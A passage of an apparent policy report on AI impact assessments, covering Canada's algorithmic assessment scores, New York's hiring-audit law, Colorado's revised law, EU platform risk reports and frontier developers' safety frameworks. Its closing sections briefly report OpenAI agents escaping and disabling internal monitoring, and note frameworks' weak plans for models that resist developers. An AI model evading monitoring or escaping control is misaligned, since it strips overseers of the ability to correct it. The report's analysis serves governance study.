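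The NTIA's conclusion outlasted the order that had required it, because both administrations left open-weight models largely unrestricted. But the sanctions debate of 2026 was about Chinese competition and distillation as well as safety. A finding that open weights add little risk does not address the argument for restricting them because a rival country makes the best ones.

### What official cost estimates leave out

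Estimates of compliance costs are the most common numbers in assessments of AI rules, but they are a poor guide to competition. The British government made this criticism of the EU's figures in the annexes to its 2023 modelling of AI regulation, the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*. It argued that an assessor who stops at compliance costs will miss several other effects:

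- heavier burdens on small firms;
- costs that companies pass on to customers;
- the loss of any systems that the law bans;
- changes in consumers' trust;
- uncertainty in the market.

The list is good and includes a possible benefit. If a rule costs companies £100 million but earns them £150 million in extra profit by increasing customers' trust in AI, a study of compliance costs alone would show a net loss instead of a £50 million gain. But nobody has good data on how much trust a rule creates, so each side can choose its own figure.

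Britain has not yet had to apply the list to a frontier AI law. The government wants international agreement on safeguards first and will seek it during its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). California's state agencies must write an economic assessment of their major regulations, but this duty did not apply to the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, because it is a statute. The legislature's fiscal committees estimate a bill's cost to the state budget, not to developers and their customers. None of the savings Niestadt itemises for the EU's amending law concerns the evaluation of frontier models.

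A useful estimate would give costs by size of developer instead of a single total. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and documenting a model costs $5 million. That adds 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. With five developers of each size, the total is $50 million, which is trivial for the industry, but paying $5 million each could put the smaller five out of business. Exempting small developers, as SB 53 does for most of its duties, moves the problem to companies just above the limit. An assessor should therefore estimate the cost for a company just above the limit, and whether companies would stay below it to avoid that cost.

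## Assessments required of algorithm users and online platforms

Some laws require organisations to assess the automated systems they use, such as software that ranks job applicants. An impact assessment of such a system is called an algorithmic impact assessment, and the organisation that wants to use the system usually writes it. Canada has required these assessments within its federal government since 2019, so they have a longer record than frontier AI assessments.

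### Canada's score

A Canadian department that wants software to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a visa, has to complete an online questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives these maximum scores for the risk questions:

| Subject | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
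| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Effects on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The percentage of points determines the system's level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). Another 41 questions cover safeguards and consultation. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for these questions can deduct 15% from its risk score.

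*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. One answer about safeguards can determine whether this requirement applies. Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to level II. With 61 points, it gets no deduction and stays at level III.

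A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points. This is strict for safeguards, because the department gets no credit for them, but lenient for risks, because a department that never checked for a problem can score lower than one that checked and found it. The weights are also value judgements. Answers about data can add slightly more points than answers about effects on people and the environment.

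The department publishes the result, and systems at level II or above also need a review by at least one expert. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department chooses the reviewers, can pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review. It can also reject their recommendations if it gives a reason.

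*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of a system that sorts applications for temporary visas. The software can find an applicant eligible, but officers make every refusal. The immigration department rated the system level II and said it had "little to no impact" on people's rights. Only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long answer.

Das and colleagues compared this assessment with Reddit posts in which applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them or how long they would have to wait. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and feared another refusal. The posts are weak evidence that the score was wrong, because the posters were not a representative sample and the software may not have caused the delays. But they point to the easily overlooked harm of longer waits, which sorting applications can cause even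 if the software never refuses anyone.

The expert review was more informative about a trade-off. Canada's National Research Council suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept using a simpler type because it was easier to explain. Publishing the review let outsiders see and question that choice.

The number of missing assessments is hard to determine. Departments had submitted only one, according to an early press report cited in Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. A federal register released in November 2025 lists 409 AI systems (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026, *Bureaucratic Silences*). But 86% of those are internal tools, and many probably make no decisions about individuals, so the register doesn't show how many assessments departments should have published.

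### New York's missing audits

The same problem arose with New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. It covers employers who rely heavily on software to select people for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law doesn't require employers to reach 0.8 or to act on a bad result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out.

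For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. These numbers don't prove that most employers broke the law, because it applies only when the software's output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of the software meets one of these conditions. If the students found no audit, the employer may not use such software, may think the law doesn't cover it, or may have posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers who answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

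If the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean that 90% had complied. If it covered 180, the figure would be 10%. The students could not find out which was closer to the truth.

The published results also look too good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Employers with the worst results have the strongest reason to hide them, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, and losing that case could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day.

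Enforcement has been weak. In June 2025, the head of the city agency responsible said that it lacked expertise in AI and discrimination, had been given no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). An audit by the State Comptroller that December suggested one reason for the low number of complaints. When auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same group. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and that the agency accepted most of the audit's recommendations.

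A December 2025 state law made explicit that employees can challenge practices with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. This makes both ignoring and publishing a bad audit riskier for employers. The city could offer temporary legal protection to employers who publish bad results and fix the problem, though that might weaken the claims of applicants who had already suffered discrimination.

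### A dental practice and a general-purpose model

Assessments like these suit software that does one job. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategy, accepts this in *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. For example, a bank that trains a model to predict who will repay a loan knows what the model is for, and its old lending records may reflect past discrimination. Pausing to check for bias makes sense because introducing the model is already slow and expensive.

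Ball then imagines the owner of a small dental practice who asks a general-purpose model to help with invoices. Within a minute the model has automated the paperwork, and has also analysed patient records and designed a pricing system that could raise revenue by 11–14%. Because the new prices might affect some groups more than others, the owner has to write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and intended uses. But the owner needs to try the model to learn what it is useful for, and can't try it before writing the assessment.

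Ball expects larger businesses to respond by centralising decisions about AI, discouraging experiments and monitoring their staff. He would exempt general-purpose models completely and limit the laws to intentional discrimination. A reader of the essay replied that a business would be irresponsible to let a system transform its work before understanding how the system works and whether it is reliable.

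Both points are reasonable, but the example is easier to resolve than Ball suggests. Preparing invoices and setting prices are separate uses of the same model. The owner could use the model for invoices immediately and test the pricing system on old records, and an assessment could then examine the results. Ball's concern about cost would remain, since a business might find dozens of such uses in a year. But his complete exemption would leave the pricing system unexamined only because a general-purpose model had designed it.

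### Colorado abandons assessments

The main example in Ball's essay is a 2024 Colorado law that required businesses to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it but immediately asked legislators to reconsider. According to CFO Dive, officials worried about its effects on innovation and competition, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing the law on 27 April 2026.

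Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 law will never take effect. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) says legislators largely adopted the plan of a working group Polis had convened. They removed the duty of care and the compulsory impact assessments. From January 2027, businesses must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them, such as one about a job, loan or health care. Someone who gets a bad outcome can receive an explanation within 30 days, correct false data and ask for a human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

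The new law partly follows the distinction between uses. It excludes general-purpose language models only if nobody configures or markets them for important decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. The law therefore probably wouldn't cover the dentist's invoices, but it could cover the pricing system. National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes that the new law has also dropped the exemption for small businesses, so the dentist can't rely on being small.

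The individual rights are useful, but they can't replace a test for bias. If software rejects 65% of women and 50% of men, each rejected woman may receive a plausible explanation without learning of the difference, so someone has to compare the groups. Colorado's experience doesn't show whether compulsory assessments would have done this well, because businesses never had to write them. But adopting the requirement didn't end the argument about costs and discrimination.

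### Risk reports by online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out a yearly assessment of the risks their services pose to society. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide revenue.

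The first platforms completed their assessments in 2023, but most became public only in late November 2024. The law allows time for an audit before publication and lets companies remove confidential information. In March 2025 a group of civil society organisations, including the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology, published an initial review. The group found that platforms had described many safeguards but given little data on whether those safeguards worked. It also found that platforms had paid too little attention to risks from their own design features, such as the systems that recommend posts.

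These organisations campaign for stricter enforcement, but anyone can check their complaint about data by reading the reports. A platform that removes twice as many harmful videos as last year may have become safer, or it may have had more to remove. The share of all views that went to harmful videos would be more informative. Platforms routinely test new features on some users before others, so they could measure how a change to recommendations affects that share.

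The clearest case of a platform changing its product came after it failed to do an assessment. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission could act quickly because it didn't have to prove that the rewards were addictive.

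In July 2025 the Commission also questioned the quality of a report, provisionally finding that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Test purchases had suggested that shoppers there were very likely to encounter illegal products. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and barriers to researchers who wanted data, rather than for the quality of a report. The barriers are still relevant because researchers need data to check what platforms write about their own risks.

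### When compliance becomes paperwork

The sociologist Lauren Edelman offered an explanation for weak assessments long before these laws existed. American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers created policies, grievance procedures and special offices, and judges gradually came to treat these as evidence of fairness, even where they achieved little. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had grown. The legal scholar Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that the same is happening in data protection, where training, audits and paper trails take the place of actual privacy.

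The theory fits Canada's questionnaire and the platforms' reports fairly well, because organisations choose much of the evidence and outsiders can mistake a complete document for proof of a safe system. Das, Tessono and colleagues similarly warn that Canada's register could become "a performative compliance exercise". The theory fits New York less well, because it predicts plenty of reassuring documents and the students found very few. Organisations' fear of lawsuits and their freedom to decide whether the law applies to them explain that result better.

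There is also some evidence of real change. One employer told the New York researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in the city because of the law, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes similar caution. Applicants don't necessarily benefit, because human recruiters can also be biased and the city doesn't require employers to audit them. Canadian officials have updated their questionnaire's criteria, requirements and scoring since 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, but these updates don't show that the systems being assessed have improved.

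Sonia Katyal, a law professor, is more hopeful about companies regulating themselves. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* she proposes that they write impact statements and adopt codes of conduct, partly because legislators had been reluctant to act. She also proposes protecting whistleblowers, which would help staff expose misleading statements.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examined diversity efforts at 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Training to reduce managers' bias did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, but making particular people or committees responsible for progress worked better. If the same is true of algorithms, an assessment will be more effective when a named official is responsible for the system's later results and has the power to stop the system.

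## Risk assessments by frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers assess their own models, much as platforms and employers assess their own systems. They usually also set the acceptable-risk threshold, the highest level of risk at which they will still release or use a model. The EU, California and New York regulate how the largest developers do this, but none of them specifies what probability of catastrophe is too high.

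### What the three regimes require

The AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk" cover those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Developers can sign the voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes a procedure with five main steps:

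1. **Identify the risks.** Every developer must consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. It must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights or from concentration of power.
2. **Analyse them.** The developer writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. An estimate can be a range of figures or just a word such as "moderate".
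3. **Compare them with a threshold.** The developer defines measurable levels of capability, explains which are acceptable, and adds a safety margin.
4. **Decide.** It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards or restrict the model, and then assess it again.
5. **Report.** It sends the Commission's AI Office its reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which they would no longer hold.

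California's SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires their safety frameworks to explain how they set thresholds, apply safeguards and review the results before a release. They must also publish summaries of their assessments with each release and send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

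Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't directly forbid releasing a model that exceeds the developer's threshold, but it makes a promise to hold back a dangerous model enforceable.

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act after legislators agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that this version would impose "broad compliance obligations" without enough detail. The final version closely follows California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the main differences are that New York's act requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, lets a state regulator write further rules, and doesn't protect whistleblowers.

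| Choice | EU code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to assess | The code names four and the developer looks for others | The law names weapons, unsupervised attacks or crimes, and escape from control |
| How much harm counts as a catastrophe | The developer decides | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Which test results count as a warning | The developer decides | The developer decides |
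| How much risk is acceptable | The developer decides and gives reasons | The developer decides |
| Whether to release | The developer decides, if it finds the risks acceptable | The developer decides, following its own framework |

None of the three calls for an estimate of what the public would gain from a release, or of how a restriction would affect competition and access. California's legislators wrote that policy should balance benefits and risks, but the assessments they required cover only catastrophic risk. They addressed access separately by planning a public computing cluster, which depends on later funding. The EU code encourages developers to reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities. That could affect which safeguard a developer picks, but it doesn't establish how much risk a medical benefit would justify.

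Some companies weigh benefits as well as risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Meta considers benefits when deciding how to release models below its most serious threshold. Google DeepMind's framework allows weaker security if the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks. In both cases the company decides how much a benefit is worth, and no law requires it to show its calculation.

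### What the safety frameworks promise

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company from 0% (no mention) to 100%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion.

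| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing them | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Even the best practices score lowest on analysis and evaluation, which includes setting the threshold. No company expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. If each tolerated a 1% chance of reaching its own limit, the expected damage would be $10 million for xAI and $2 billion for OpenAI, taking OpenAI's limit as $200 billion.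 Two companies could therefore report the same probability of unacceptable harm but be describing very different levels of risk.

Hardly any company described a way to discover kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them. Plans for controlling a model that resists its developers mostly described future research.

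The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, so low scores are unsurprising in a young industry. Stelling and colleagues scored written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing a report on the model, although it had promised to share evaluation results. A month later it published a final framework that left out specific thresholds from an earlier draft, and Grok 4's hacking abilities had exceeded those thresholds. The scores also involve judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Small differences between companies' scores mean little, but anyone can read the frameworks to check the finding that none of them gives a probability.

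The state laws may discourage precise commitments, because a company can face a penalty for breaking a promise to stop training at a measured threshold but can hardly violate a statement that it "may consider" stopping. New York's regulator could use its rulemaking power to require clearer thresholds. In California, legislators would probably have to change the law.

### From test result to release

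Risk assessments can require judgement when test results are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. The company's framework at the time required stricter protections, called ASL-3, for models above a certain level of capability. Anthropic's tests didn't settle whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that level, but the company released it with the stricter protections. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic called such evaluations "inherently challenging" and said they take longer as a model approaches a threshold.

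| Stage | What Anthropic had to do | Where judgement entered |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Find out what the model could do | Whether the testers had drawn out its full ability |
| Threshold | Compare the results with a level described in words | How to treat a model that might have reached it |
| Safeguards | Make dangerous help hard to obtain | What "highly unlikely" and "greatly increases" mean in its standard |
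| Release | Send reports on capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a responsible officer | Whether the evidence was good enough |

The standard for safeguards, which Stelling and colleagues quote, required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely" to obtain information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause a catastrophe. The increase was relative to "other available tools", so Anthropic also had to choose a baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers got past the safeguards in 2% of attempts. One reader could call that highly unlikely, while another could object that a determined attacker would try 100 times.

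Anthropic's caution was reasonable because it reduced the danger from a mistaken test while still letting people use the model. But another company could have taken the same uncertain result as a reason to keep its ordinary safeguards, and the test alone would not have shown which company was right. The choice depended on how much a company was willing to inconvenience users to guard against an ability it hadn't confirmed. Anthropic replaced this version of its framework in February 2026.

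### Matching a rival's weaker safeguards

Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic stated in its framework at the time that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk "would be small". It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

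OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions. To lower its safeguards, the company must confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and less protected, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The argument for such clauses is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is available without safeguards. Blocking the same answers in a closed model would then stop few attackers, inconvenience legitimate users, and send customers to the open-weight model.

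Relaxing safeguards because a rival's are weaker leaves the total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. These conditions often fail. Accidents depend on how many people use a model, so if a popular chatbot starts giving worse medical advice, more people get bad advice even if a smaller competitor's advice was already bad. A company also rarely knows enough about a rival's safeguards to be sure they are weaker. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade its regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

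They also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small increases add up to a large one. Suppose six companies each have an independent 0.2% yearly chance of causing a serious incident. Each is willing to add 0.3 percentage points, which it considers a small change, when a rival has weaker safeguards.

| | Yearly risk from each company | Yearly chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|
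| At the start | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| After each company has lowered its safeguards once | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| After each has done so twice | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| After each has done so three times | 1.1% | 6.4% |

By the end, the companies have made 18 decisions, each of which added no more than 0.3 percentage points, but together they raised the total more than fivefold. If a government had set a limit of 2% for the whole industry, the third decision would have exceeded it. OpenAI's conditions would slow this process, because a company that stays more protective than its rival cannot weaken its safeguards further until a rival does so again. But a new entrant with few safeguards could start another round, and no company is responsible for the total.

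The laws use different baselines. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model". The exclusion covers information available in a library, for example, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. New York's law contains the same exclusion. The EU code is closer to the companies' approach on security. It doesn't require a developer to protect a model against theft if a more capable open-weight model exists, which makes some sense because a thief would gain little. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code lets developers use the same reasoning to weaken their safeguards against misuse.

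### Do these duties protect incumbents?

Critics of Amodei's pacing plan accuse leading companies of using safety rules to keep out competitors. The state laws contain several protections against this. A start-up with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments, even if its model is among the most powerful. It must still publish basic information, such as the model's intended uses, and report serious incidents, but the financial penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts academic research at the state's universities and charges the regulator's costs to large developers.

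The EU's threshold depends on the model, so a small company that trains a large model can face the full procedure. The fixed costs are a greater burden for a small company than for a leading developer. The EU code lets smaller companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside testing. This could reduce their costs, but they would still have to pay for much of the testing.

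The EU code's rules on similar models give established developers a less obvious advantage. A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a new model if the model is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code, and the developer must know it in detail. An established company can use one of its own earlier models, but a newcomer must find a suitable model whose weights and other necessary information it can obtain. The rule avoids pointless repetition, but it also makes a developer's second model cheaper to assess than its first.

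Open-weight developers get little special treatment. In the two states, publishing a model's weights counts as releasing it. The EU exempts many open models from some transparency duties, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer has to protect them from theft. But several of the code's suggested safeguards, such as monitoring requests or limiting access to trusted users, don't work on copies that other people run, so the developer has to rely more on methods such as removing dangerous material from the training data.

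Judging by its history, California's SB 53 doesn't look like a plan by incumbents to burden their rivals. The governor vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, because of objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI and similar companies then raised concerns about SB 53. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

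The incumbents may still have gained from the law's design. The legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and then made such frameworks compulsory. Compliance costs those companies little, while a growing competitor has to build the same system once it passes the revenue limit. The advantage is probably modest, since that competitor would already have half a billion dollars in revenue.

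#### Regulating companies instead of models

The revenue limit means the state laws partly regulate companies rather than individual models. There is a good case for going further and supervising whole companies. A regulator could then examine how a company tests, protects and uses models internally. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. A large company can afford this supervision, and its revenue is easier to verify than the computing power behind each model. California already counts affiliates' revenue, so a large group can't avoid the rules by giving the work to a small subsidiary.

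The main objection is that danger doesn't always grow with revenue. A small company could train a model with dangerous biological abilities, or publish a modified version of another developer's model. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future, which might require another law. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, after considering the views of the open-source community and others.

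Governments could supervise large companies as a whole and also test any model with signs of a particularly dangerous ability. Small and open-weight developers would then face some of the burden that the revenue limit spares them. Public funding could reduce the cost of those tests, but it wouldn't help a developer whose model failed.

### Who checks the developers

The 2024 survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* asked experts about independent audits of models before release. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that audits would reduce it, and 98% thought them technically feasible. SB 1047 included outside audits, but SB 53 doesn't. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has predicted that such provisions could return under California's next governor. For now, a large developer in either state must describe its approach to outside evaluation and disclose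 how far outside evaluators were involved, which could be not at all.

The EU code goes further by requiring independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to a safe one or the developer can't find anyone qualified. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. Evaluators should get enough computing power, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. According to the code, at least 20 working days is suitable for most evaluations.

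The code requires an independent evaluator to have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Anthropic's reported $1 billion contract with Accenture shows how hard this is to apply. The $200 million a year may be a small part of a large consultancy's income but the entire budget of the team doing the work. Team members could reasonably fear for their jobs even if the consultancy would survive losing the client.

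Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside each company has a similar problem. The evaluators would see unfinished models and everyday practices that a visitor might miss, but they would rely on the company's cooperation and might come to share its staff's outlook. A possible remedy is to adapt New York's method of charging large developers for the regulator's costs. A regulator could collect the money and choose the evaluators itself, so that developers would pay for the evaluations but could not dismiss the evaluators.

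Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied included a promise not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic had committed to a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. The EU code normally lets a developer delay publication by no more than 30 working days when evaluators test a model already on the market and follow its disclosure rules.

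The UK AI Security Institute avoids the problem of payment because the British government funds it. In 2024 it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release against Anthropic's earlier model. Such a test can show that a new model is better at hacking than the last one, but not whether the improvement is acceptable. Similarly, both sides of the dispute over open-weight models can cite the institute's finding about how closely those models trail the frontier on hacking.

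No outside assessment produced agreement in the two largest disputes of 2026 over whether a model was safe. Anthropic and the Commerce Department never agreed on a test for Fable 5. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, but California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

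Bonta accuses OpenAI of being a public nuisance and of unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These claims could have much larger consequences than a $1 million penalty under SB 53. They may also fit the incident better, because SB 53 treats loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. However, its clause on models that deceive their developers might apply.

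The complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings gave the state evidence, but they did not settle whether OpenAI's testing had been adequate. Their use in the complaint also gives other developers a reason to publish less about their own failures unless the law requires disclosure.
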